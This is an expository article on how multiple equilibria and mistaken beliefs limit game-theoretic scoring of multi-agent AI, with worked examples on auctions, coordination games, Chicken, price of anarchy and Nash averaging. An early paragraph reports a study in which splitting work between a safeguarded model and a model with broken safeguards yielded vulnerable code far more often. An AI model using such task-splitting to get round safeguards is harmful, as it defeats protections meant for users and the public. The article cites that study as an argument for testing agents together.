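# How multiple equilibria and mistaken beliefs limit the game-theoretic evaluation of multi-agent AI

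## What does a game-theoretic evaluation of an AI agent measure?

Game-theoretic evaluation scores AI agents whose results depend on what other agents do. The evaluator models the interaction as a mathematical game, works out how the other agents would behave if each served its own interest well, and scores the agent by how well it does when they behave that way. Researchers have applied the method to auction bidders, poker and Go programs, simulated financial markets and a season of Premier League football.

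Ordinary benchmarks don't need game theory. An arithmetic problem is equally hard no matter who else attempts it, so the percentage of correct answers depends only on the agent's own answers. A negotiating agent has no such score, because its results also depend on its co-players, the other agents in the game, which are opponents where interests conflict and partners where they coincide. Suppose an agent insists on 60% of whatever sum is on the table. It earns 60% every time against agents that accept anything, but nothing against a copy of itself, because the two demands add up to 120%. Its average therefore varies with the mix of co-players, which someone has to choose.

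Most testing has avoided the choice of co-players by leaving them out. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. They describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that illustrates what isolated tests miss. Individual language models succeeded at generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards (Claude 3 Opus) and a weaker one with its safeguards broken (Llama 2 70B), the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Joint testing would require rival developers to coordinate, which they may not want to do for commercial reasons. Even an evaluator with access to every system would still have to decide which co-players count and how much, and game theory offers one way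 to decide.

### Strategies, equilibria and deviation gains

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ that gives player $i$ a number for every combination of strategies. A pure strategy $s_i$ is one definite plan. A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its payoff is the expected value

$$u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i\sim\sigma_i,\;s_{-i}\sim\sigma_{-i}}\left[u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\right],$$

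where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$.

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates these terms with a standard example, "Bach or Stravinsky". Two people, Row and Column, would rather go to a concert together than apart, but Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
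| **Row: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player most against given behaviour of the others:

$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

If Row believes that Column will choose Bach with probability $q$, Row expects a payoff of $3q$ from Bach and $2(1-q)$ from Stravinsky. Bach is therefore Row's best response when $q$ is above 2/5, and Stravinsky is when $q$ is below 2/5.

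A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies $\sigma^*$, one per player, in which everybody is already playing a best response:

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } s_i'.$$

The players choose independently. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that they neither collaborate nor communicate. Bach or Stravinsky has three such equilibria: both players go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or Row picks Bach with probability 3/5 while Column picks it with probability 2/5. In the third they often miss each other and average 1.2 apiece, which is less than the 2 that either would get by simply giving way to the other's taste. (Wellman and colleagues print this mixed equilibrium as 2/3 and 1/3, which are the right figures for payoffs of 2 and 1 but not for the 3 and 2 in their table.)

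When a set of strategies is not an equilibrium, the deviation gain, or regret, measures how far off it is for each player:

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

If Row goes to Bach and Column to Stravinsky, both get 0. Either player could have got 2 by switching alone, so each has a deviation gain of 2. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's deviation gain is zero.

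Players who can coordinate have more options. Let them toss a fair coin in public and both go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Each now averages 2.5. No pair of independent strategies can produce this pattern, because two people tossing separate coins would end up at different concerts half the time. To cover such cases, game theorists use a joint distribution $P$ over everyone's strategies. A device draws a combination $s$ from $P$ and recommends to each player its own part. $P$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the device from the start and committing to one fixed strategy:

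$$\sum_{s} P(s)\,u_i(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} P(s)\,u_i(s_i',s_{-i})\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } s_i'.$$

With the coin, a Row player who commits to Bach in advance gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. This averages 1.5, which is less than Row gets by following the coin. The stricter correlated equilibrium also requires that a player cannot gain by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. *Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) compares the two definitions and explains that they differ in when the player deviates. The timing makes no difference in a two-by-two game, because committing to Bach changes a player's behaviour only when the device would have recommended Stravinsky.

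Coarse correlated equilibria matter especially for AI agents because learning programs tend to reach them. Suppose two programs play each other for $T$ rounds, and let $R(T)$ be a program's total shortfall against the best single action it could have chosen with hindsight. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that the average of their joint play over the $T$ rounds is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\mathbb{E}[R(T)]/T$. This error approaches zero as $T$ grows if the expected shortfall grows more slowly than $T$. No comparable guarantee exists for Nash equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum.

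### From simulated play to a payoff table

Nobody can write out the payoff table of Go or of an electricity market, so evaluators usually use empirical game-theoretic analysis. They pick a manageable number of candidate agents, run every combination through a simulator many times, and enter the average results in a table. They then analyse the table as a game in which each player makes a single move, choosing which agent to field. A trained program that makes thousands of decisions in a match becomes one row. Rows can also be coarser than individual programs, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses distinct styles of play as its rows.

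In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to what it has already won. This gives 27 combinations of strategies, but only ten are distinct if we ignore which bidder is which. They ran 10,000 simulations of the distinct combinations. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches alone to 0.7 earns 28.9, so "everyone uses 0.3" is a Nash equilibrium of the table of average payoffs, and the only one in pure strategies.

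The evaluation finds an equilibrium only among the strategies that somebody entered. When Wellman and colleagues tried a fraction of 0.4 against two bidders at 0.3, it earned about 50.5, which was not enough to upset the equilibrium at 0.3. The table has no entry for 0.2, so we can't tell from it whether a bidder would gain by switching to that fraction. Sampling error also matters here, even with 10,000 runs. When everyone bids 0.5, each bidder earns 36.8, and a bidder who drops to 0.3 earns 36.9. If that difference of 0.1 had gone the other way, everyone bidding 0.5 would have been a second equilibrium. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents and players, so in larger studies evaluators simulate only part of the table and estimate the remaining payoffs or draw conclusions without them.

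### The scores that come out of the table

An evaluator can calculate several different scores from the same table. The scores for the auction are below. Wellman and colleagues report the payoffs against equilibrium co-players, and the rest are calculated from their figures.

| Fraction bid | Average payoff over all co-players | Payoff against equilibrium co-players | Deviation gain at the equilibrium | Probability of play in equilibrium |
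|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38.8 | 51.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 | 22.6 | 0 |

The average payoff looks like the score with no theory in it. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, point out that it contains an assumption all the same: it is the payoff against co-players who pick among the available strategies uniformly at random. Real opponents favour their stronger strategies, and the average also moves with whatever happens to be in the pool. Against two co-players who both bid 0.7, the 0.5 bidder earns 29.9 and the 0.3 bidder only 28.0. An evaluator who padded the pool with enough copies of the 0.7 bidder would therefore see 0.5 overtake 0.3 on average payoff, though nothing about either had changed. (Ratings that adding copies cannot move have the property of clone invariance.)

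Scoring against an equilibrium replaces the uniform mix with the behaviour of co-players who have no reason to change what they are doing. In the general form that Marris and colleagues give, the rating of strategy $s_i$ under a joint distribution $P$ is

$$r_i(s_i) = \sum_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\,P(s_{-i}\mid s_i),$$

that is, what player $i$ can expect on the occasions when it plays $s_i$. If $P$ is a Nash equilibrium the condition drops out, since the others choose independently, and the rating is the plain payoff $u_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}^*)$ in the table's third column. If $P$ is a correlated distribution that never uses $s_i$, the formula is undefined and the agent gets no rating at all unless the evaluator adds some further rule.

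The deviation gain at the equilibrium is the amount a player loses by using this agent when everyone else plays the equilibrium, so the best agents score zero. Within one equilibrium, it ranks agents exactly as the payoff does. The probability of play in equilibrium is a much cruder measure. It is 0 for both the bidder who falls 7.3 short and the one who falls 22.6 short, so it is more useful for identifying which agents matter than for grading the others.

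In the auction, all the scores rank the three bidders in the same order, apart from the tie in the last column, but they measure different things. The gap between the 0.3 and 0.5 bidders is 1.6 on average and 7.3 against equilibrium co-players, and which gap is relevant depends on who else will be bidding.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are the favourable case

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is a simple example. The players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails, and Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 to Column if they differ.

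| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Every finite game of this type has a value $v$, a payoff that Row can guarantee itself and to which Column can hold Row down:

$$v = \max_{\sigma_1}\min_{s_2} u_1(\sigma_1,s_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{s_1} u_1(s_1,\sigma_2).$$

In matching pennies $v = 0$, and each player secures it by showing heads half the time. The value gives a natural zero point for measuring weakness. The exploitability of a strategy is its loss, relative to the value, against the opponent that exploits it best:

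$$\text{expl}(\sigma_1) = v - \min_{s_2} u_1(\sigma_1,s_2).$$

A Row player who shows heads 70% of the time loses 0.4 per round on average to a Column player who always shows tails, so Row's exploitability is 0.4. A Row player who always shows heads has an exploitability of 1. The evaluator can compute exploitability without predicting how actual opponents will behave, because the formula assumes the opponent uses the strategy that is worst for the player being evaluated.

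Having several equilibria does little harm in a two-person zero-sum game. Nash remarked in *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950) that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs, and that this need not hold in general. Seven proves the same for correlated equilibria, which all give $v$ to one player and $-v$ to the other. It also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, since either player can always commit in advance to a strategy that guarantees its value.

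The strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if the players take their parts from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. To see why, suppose (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are both equilibria of a two-by-two game, and let $u$ be Row's payoff. Column will not leave Left in the first equilibrium, so $u(\text{Up, Left}) \le u(\text{Up, Right})$. Row will not leave Down in the second, so $u(\text{Up, Right}) \le u(\text{Down, Right})$. The two remaining conditions give $u(\text{Down, Right}) \le u(\text{Down, Left}) \le u(\text{Up, Left})$. The chain starts and ends with $u(\text{Up, Left})$, so all four payoffs are equal and neither player loses from a mismatch. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, both players get nothing if Row plays its part of the Bach equilibrium and Column plays its part of the Stravinsky equilibrium.

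Even in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent whose strategy is not part of any equilibrium may score worse against one equilibrium opponent than against another. The restriction to two players is also essential, because any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a passive player whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. The new game keeps all the equilibria of the original, along with the differences between them.

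### Two assumptions, and an objection

Outside the two-player zero-sum case, scoring an agent against an equilibrium assumes that the evaluator knows which equilibrium applies and that the co-players will behave as it prescribes. The first assumption matters because, as Wellman and colleagues note in passing, a game with several equilibria has a separate deviation gain for each. In Bach or Stravinsky, a Row agent that always chooses Bach has a deviation gain of 0 at the Bach equilibrium and 2 at the Stravinsky one, while an agent that always chooses Stravinsky has 3 and 0, so the choice of equilibrium can reverse their ranking. The second assumption matters because a player can be wrong about what the others will do. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player who makes this mistake still gets at least the value of the game. In Bach or Stravinsky, a Row player who goes to the Bach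 concert expecting to meet Column gets 0 instead of 3 if Column doesn't come.

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2007) argued that research on learning among several agents pursues distinct agendas that should be kept apart, and that researchers often don't state which one they are pursuing. They identified five coherent agendas: calculating equilibria, describing how people or animals actually learn, determining which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, designing agents that share a goal, and designing a single agent that earns a high reward among others with goals of their own. Equilibrium is the output of the first agenda but nearly irrelevant to the fourth, where agents cannot deviate from what their designer prescribes. Most evaluation of AI agents seems to belong to the fifth, and there, they say, reaching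 an equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

Their best-known illustration is rock-paper-scissors. Its only Nash equilibrium is to throw each of the three at random with equal probability, and a player who does so has zero exploitability. Such a player also has even odds against every opponent, weak or strong, and they say the winners of the world championships are never equilibrium players. The 2005 champion, out of 495 entrants, said that he tried to read his opponents' minds. They admit that the example is partly humorous. They expect two players who repeat the game for long enough to drift towards the equilibrium, especially if the players are computer programs, and they say approximate equilibria have been a real help in building poker programs. Still, the example shows that low exploitability and high winnings against the actual field are different achievements, though either could be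 called being good at the game.

A second example of theirs bears more directly on how a score can mislead.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row: Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives Row a higher payoff than Up whatever Column does, and Column's best response to Down is Left, so in a single round the equilibrium is (Down, Left) and Row gets 2. An evaluator who scored agents from this table would give "always Up" a deviation gain of 1 and rank it below "always Down". But if the game repeats and Column adapts to Row's play, Column settles on Left against "always Down" and learns to play Right against "always Up", which then gets 3 a round. The lower-ranked agent earns more because its behaviour changes what Column does. An evaluator could detect this by simulating the repeated game with adaptive co-players and entering those results in the table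 instead, but would first have to decide that adaptive co-players were the ones that mattered.

The paper drew several replies. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised its account of the intersection of game theory and AI but argued that multiagent learning includes more than can usefully be described in game-theoretic terms. Tuyls and Parsons, in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007), agreed with much of the paper but thought the field's central concerns were rather narrow compared with the range of work that Shoham and colleagues had identified.

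Shoham and Powers had already proposed a standard for the fifth agenda. A learning agent should earn close to the best possible payoff against a class of target opponents, which the evaluator must specify before the test. Against any other opponent, it should earn nearly as much as it could guarantee itself. It should also do well against copies of itself.

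## Why can one agent receive several different scores?

In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent's rank depended on which concert the evaluator chose as the equilibrium. Each strategy in that game is a convention, a way to coordinate that helps a player only if its partner follows it too. Adding an agent that plays safe widens the spread of scores.

Suppose an evaluator tests three agents that work in pairs. A and B follow rival conventions. C can adapt to either convention, but two copies of C do badly together because each waits for the other to take the lead. The table gives the row agent's payoff when it works with the column agent.

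| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The game is symmetric, so the co-player's payoff comes from the same table with the roles swapped. When A meets C, for example, A gets 1 and C gets 3.

### Three agents, five equilibria

All-A, where both players field A, is an equilibrium. The best response to A is A, which earns 4 where C would earn 3 and B nothing, so neither player has a reason to change. All-B is also an equilibrium, because the best response to B is B. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that each player has exactly one best response. All-C is not an equilibrium, because a player facing C does better with B.

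In the other equilibria the players mix, and a player will mix only between strategies that earn the same. If the co-player uses A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the three agents earn

$$u(A)=4a+c,\qquad u(B)=3b+2c,\qquad u(C)=3a+2b+c.$$

Setting $u(A)=u(C)$ gives $a=2b$, and setting $u(B)=u(C)$ gives $c=3a-b=5b$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so in the symmetric mixed equilibrium $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1/4, 1/8 and 5/8, and every agent earns 13/8, or 1.625. The last two equilibria are asymmetric. In one, Row plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, while Column plays A with probability 1/5 and C with probability 4/5. In the other, the players swap these strategies.

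| Co-player's behaviour | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent equally often (plain average) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2 |
| All-A equilibrium | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All-B equilibrium | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 1.625 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Lopsided equilibrium, agent in Row's seat | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Lopsided equilibrium, agent in Column's seat | 2.67 | 1 | 2.67 |

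The ranking reverses because the gap between two agents depends on which agent the co-player uses. A's lead over B is $4a-3b-c$, which is 4 when the co-player always uses A and −3 when it always uses B. In a strict equilibrium where everyone uses the same agent, that agent is the only best response to itself, so it must rank first. In any symmetric game with two such equilibria, a different agent therefore ranks first in each.

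C has the highest plain average, but it doesn't rank first alone in any of the five equilibria. If C were a player's only best response, that player would always play it. The co-player would then switch to B, and C is not the best response to B. But C is never far behind, as its largest deviation gain at any of the five equilibria is 1, compared with 3 for A and 4 for B.

The three agents tie in the symmetric mixed equilibrium because the players would not mix all three if one earned more. Ranking the agents by their probability of play would put C first, at 5/8, even though it earns the same as the others.

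Correlated equilibria add further scores. Let a public coin send both players to A with probability $p$ and to B otherwise. Each player wants to follow the coin whatever $p$ is, so there are infinitely many of these equilibria. The conditional rating of Marris and colleagues gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 3, and leaves C without a score because the coin never selects it. An evaluator could instead score each agent by what a player would earn by committing to it in advance. With a fair coin, A then scores 2, B scores 1.5 and C scores 2.5, so C ranks first even though the equilibrium is the same.

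### How the number of equilibria grows

In a pure coordination game, two players choose among $n$ conventions, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If both pick with equal probability from the same set of $k$ conventions, choosing any convention in the set earns $1/k$ on average and choosing any other earns 0, so neither player can gain by changing. Every non-empty set of conventions therefore gives an equilibrium, for a total of $2^n-1$. There are 7 equilibria for three conventions, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

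An agent that always follows the first convention scores $1/k$ in the equilibria that include that convention and 0 in the rest. With ten conventions, it beats an agent that always follows the second in 256 equilibria, loses to it in 256, and ties with it in the other 511. The two agents are equally good, but an evaluator who computed only one equilibrium could easily conclude that one agent was better.

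Quint and Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that a two-player game with $n$ strategies per player has at most $2^n-1$ equilibria. The conjecture excludes degenerate games, whose payoffs contain exact ties that can produce infinitely many equilibria. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) recount in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* that other mathematicians proved the conjecture for up to four strategies, but von Stengel refuted it for six or more in 1999. His first counterexample had six strategies per player and 75 equilibria, more than the 63 the conjecture allowed. The case of five strategies stayed open until *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) proved that the maximum is 31, as conjectured.

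An evaluator probably needn't worry about the record-breaking games, because their payoffs require such high numerical precision that Ickstadt and colleagues think them unlikely to arise in practice. The coordination game doesn't need such precision, since small changes to its payoffs preserve all $2^n-1$ equilibria and only shift them slightly. Ickstadt and colleagues also cite a result by McLennan and Berg that the average number of equilibria in games with random payoffs grows exponentially, under certain assumptions about how the payoffs are drawn.

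An evaluator who considers only symmetric equilibria, in which both players behave alike, can still face exponentially many. *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) notes that a non-degenerate symmetric game has at most $2^n-1$ symmetric equilibria, but the coordination game already has that many. Games close to zero-sum can also have exponentially many equilibria. This is true of rank-1 games, in which the two players' payoffs in each cell add up to a number for the row times a number for the column, instead of to zero.

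### Repeated games and Clifton's Chicken

When agents meet repeatedly, they can base their behaviour on what happened before, which usually makes the number of equilibria infinite. By the folk theorem, if the game repeats forever, an equilibrium can produce any long-run average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages, and each threatens a long punishment if the other departs from it. A player doesn't gain by departing, because the punishment can hold it down to the amount it could guarantee itself.

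In the three-agent game, a player can guarantee itself an average of 1.6 by using A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5. If two players choose agents from that table repeatedly, forever, any attainable pair of averages is an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets at least 1.6. If an evaluator knows only that both players are in equilibrium and earn the same average, that average could be anywhere between 1.6 and 4.

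Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, used the theorem to argue that we can infer little about how well an agent will do from knowing that it plays an equilibrium strategy. His example is a repeated game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to give way, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The averages he reports imply the following payoffs, with player 1's first.

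| Who gives way | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1.5, 2 |
| Player 2 | 5, −1 |

Player 1 can guarantee itself −1.5 by always giving way, and player 2 can guarantee itself −1 in the same way. Any attainable outcome that gives both players more than these amounts can occur in equilibrium, including two that are arguably fair. If the players take turns giving way, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. If player 1 gives way 12 times for every 7 times that player 2 does, both average about 0.9.

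Suppose that one developer trains its agents to take turns, another trains its agents on the 12-to-7 schedule, and both back their schedules with threats. An agent from the first developer plays as player 1 against an agent from the second. In round one, both schedules have player 1 giving way, so the agents don't crash. In round two, the first agent expects player 2 to give way, while the second expects eleven more concessions from player 1. Neither gives way, and they crash. Each agent treats this as a violation and punishes the other by refusing to give way, so they crash again. Each could have avoided the crashes by always giving way. If an evaluator had tested each agent with a partner from its own developer, both would have earned their full equilibrium payoffs without crashing.

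Clifton stresses that neither player has to be irrational for this to happen. Earlier work had warned that an agent trained to play an equilibrium strategy might do badly with people, because people don't always play optimally. In his example both players follow equilibrium strategies, but the strategies belong to different equilibria. He suggests that developers could agree beforehand on how their agents will choose. They could even remove the problem by building a single agent together, though he doubts that anyone can count on it.

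### Scores for a whole system

An evaluator may want to score a whole system of agents instead of one agent, for example by the total payoff $W$ of everyone in it. The usual measures compare this total in equilibrium with the best total that a central planner could arrange. Writing $E$ for the set of equilibria,

$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{\max_s W(s)}{\min_{\sigma\in E}W(\sigma)},\qquad \text{price of stability}=\frac{\max_s W(s)}{\max_{\sigma\in E}W(\sigma)}.$$

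The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium and the price of stability uses the best. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium is as good as the best possible outcome. If the evaluator measures costs instead of payoffs, the numerator and denominator swap in both fractions.

In the three-agent game, the planner gets the best total, 8, by having all agents use A. The five equilibria have totals of 8 (all-A), 6 (all-B), about 4.27 (each of the lopsided equilibria) and 3.25 (the symmetric mixed equilibrium). The price of stability is therefore 8/8 = 1, and the price of anarchy is 8/3.25, or about 2.46. According to *Technical Perspective*, an introduction to the subject, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou began this line of work in 1999 by comparing the optimum with the worst pure equilibrium. By that narrower definition, the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33. Depending on the measure, the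 same system could be losing nothing, a quarter of the best total or nearly 60% of it.

The gap between the two measures can still help an evaluator decide what to fix. The lecture notes *Price of Anarchy* point out that when the price of stability is small, the difficulty is getting everyone to the good equilibrium. Here, no player would gain by leaving all-A, so an evaluator would try to coordinate the agents before trying to change their incentives.

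The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts, a weakness that *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nobody's incentives, so the equilibria and the gaps between agents stay the same. But adding 10 to each agent's payoff in the example lowers the price of anarchy from 2.46 to 28/23.25, or 1.20. Subtracting 1.5 instead raises it to 5/0.25, or 20. An evaluator who reports a price of anarchy should therefore say what a payoff of zero means.

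### Can learning agents end up in the worst equilibrium?

Piliouras and colleagues also argue that learning agents would hardly ever reach the equilibria behind some famous worst-case figures. They examine congestion games, in which players share resources, such as roads, whose cost to each user rises as more players use them. If the cost rises linearly and its formula has no negative terms, the total cost at any equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum, and textbook examples reach exactly that figure. In the bad equilibrium of those examples, every player is indifferent between staying put and switching. This is still a Nash equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance moves learning players away from it. Under a broad class of smooth learning rules, the starting points that lead to it form a set of size zero.

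This doesn't show that worst-case equilibria are unstable in general, and Piliouras and colleagues don't claim that it does. They grant that ordinary strict equilibria attract learners who start nearby. To test the idea on the three-agent game, we need a result that applies beyond congestion games. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) provides one for a standard family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader. A player using one of these rules keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned and favours the strategies with the highest totals, with a penalty that stops it from committing too quickly. The paper proves that an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby learners only if it is strict. Earlier research had already shown that strict equilibria do both.

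Part of the proof uses a cloud of slightly different starting points, described by the players' running totals. As the players learn, the cloud moves and changes shape but keeps the same volume, so it can't shrink onto an equilibrium in which the players mix all their strategies. Equilibria that mix only some of the strategies need a longer argument. This version of the theorem assumes that players learn continuously and know what every strategy would have earned. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, reached the same conclusion for players who learn in steps from noisy feedback, or only from the payoffs they receive.

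By this test, all-A and all-B are stable and the three mixed equilibria are not. For example, suppose the co-player's probabilities in the symmetric mixed equilibrium drift from 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625 to 0.28, 0.10 and 0.62. A now earns 1.74, C 1.66 and B 1.54, so learners shift further towards A. If the probabilities drift to 0.22, 0.15 and 0.63 instead, B earns the most, at 1.71, and learners shift towards B.

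The price of anarchy of 2.46 therefore comes from an equilibrium where learners wouldn't stay, and excluding the mixed equilibria lowers it to 1.33. Learners would stay at all-B, the worst of the pure equilibria, and may even favour it. Suppose both players begin by using each agent a third of the time and gradually shift towards whatever earns more, following the standard multiplicative-weights rule. C earns the most at first and grows to nearly half of play. B does better against C than A does, so B then grows and eventually replaces both of the others. The players end up at all-B with 3 each, although 4 each was available. Some other starting mixes would have led them to all-A.

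Requiring stability therefore removes three of the five equilibria and leaves the two whose scores for A and B differ most. An evaluator could choose between these two by the share of starting points that lead to each. Wellman and colleagues mention auction research that used this share to measure a strategy's fitness, but the share depends on which starting points the evaluator considers likely.

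Discarding every unstable equilibrium would also go too far. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, which is mixed, and the rule would discard it even though it correctly gives the value of the game. Learning can also produce results worse than any equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues analyse a large crowd of drivers choosing between two identical roads, where the delay is proportional to the number of cars raised to the power $p$. In the only equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and both roads are equally fast, which is the best possible arrangement. But if drivers react strongly to recent delays, most of the crowd swings back and forth between the roads. As the reactions get stronger, the average delay approaches $2^p$ times the optimum, which is four times when $p=2$.

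### When several equilibria do no harm

Multiple equilibria affect the choice of agent, as well as the scores, unless every equilibrium ranks the same agent first. Two different strict equilibria of a two-player game always disagree about the best agent. If Row used the same agent in both, Column's single best response would also be the same in both, and they would be one equilibrium. Row must therefore use a different agent in each, and that agent ranks first, without ties, in its own equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column.

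The reply works better for narrower questions. Suppose the evaluator compares C with an agent D that earns half a point less than C against every possible co-player. No player would use D in a Nash equilibrium, so adding it creates no new equilibria, and C beats D by half a point in all five. With three or more players, the equilibria may also differ only in what the co-players do, without affecting the score of the agent under test. For example, two co-players might have to settle on a common radio channel, while the agent earns the same whichever they pick.

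To check whether the equilibria agree in a two-player game, an evaluator can list them all, score every agent at each one and compare the orders. For small tables, the evaluator can find the equilibria by hand by picking the agents that each player might use, solving for the probabilities that make those agents earn the same, and rejecting the solution if a probability is negative or an unused agent would earn more. In a non-degenerate game both players use the same number of agents, which leaves 19 combinations to try in a game with three agents. For larger tables, Ickstadt and colleagues recommend the program lrsNash as the best method for finding all the equilibria of a two-player game. Its running time can still grow exponentially, because the number of equilibria can too.

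With more than two players the equations are no longer linear, and a complete list is often out of reach. A cautious test is available, though, because every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. To compare agents $x$ and $y$ in player $i$'s seat, take

$$D(P)=\sum_s P(s)\left[u_i(x,s_{-i})-u_i(y,s_{-i})\right],$$

the difference between what the player would earn by committing to $x$ and by committing to $y$. Both this difference and the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are linear in $P$, so standard linear programming can find the smallest and largest values of $D$ over all such equilibria. If both are positive, $x$ beats $y$ in every Nash equilibrium, and nobody has had to list them. If one is positive and the other negative, the test is inconclusive, since the extreme values may come from equilibria that are not Nash.

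The size of a disagreement matters too. If the near-tie in Wellman and colleagues' auction had made "everyone bids 0.5" a second equilibrium, the 0.5 bidder would have led there by a very small margin, far less than the 0.3 bidder's lead at the other equilibrium.

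## Can a rule for choosing one equilibrium give a defensible score?

If a game's equilibria rank the agents differently, an evaluator can adopt a rule that picks one equilibrium from any game and use it to score the agents. This makes the score repeatable, but the evaluator still has to justify the choice of equilibrium. The choice is easiest to justify in two-player zero-sum games.

### Nash averaging and copied agents

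In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating for agents that play each other in pairs. They take the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ and convert it to log-odds, $A_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$. An even match has log-odds of 0, and a 99% chance of winning has log-odds of 4.6. Two imaginary players then each choose a team, meaning a probability distribution over the agents, and each wants the team with the better odds. This game is zero-sum with a value of 0, so an equilibrium team $p^*$ is one that no other team beats on average. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that team:

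$$n_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j.$$

If several teams qualify, the rule selects the one with the highest entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which grows as a distribution spreads its probability more evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that there is always exactly one such team because, in a two-player zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, and entropy has only one maximum on a set with that property.

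Nash averaging is meant to be clone-invariant, which means that adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Each agent has an average log-odds of 0, which seems right, since none is better than the others. If a second copy of C is added, A's average falls to −1.15 and B's rises to 1.15, because A loses to both copies and B beats both. Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same weakness, since it is essentially an average of log-odds. Under Nash averaging, the equilibrium team gives each of the three original agents a probability of 1/3. With the copy added, the two copies of C split its third, and every rating stays at 0.

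Cycles like this occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues cite results for two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs favored the wrong program in two of these three pairings.

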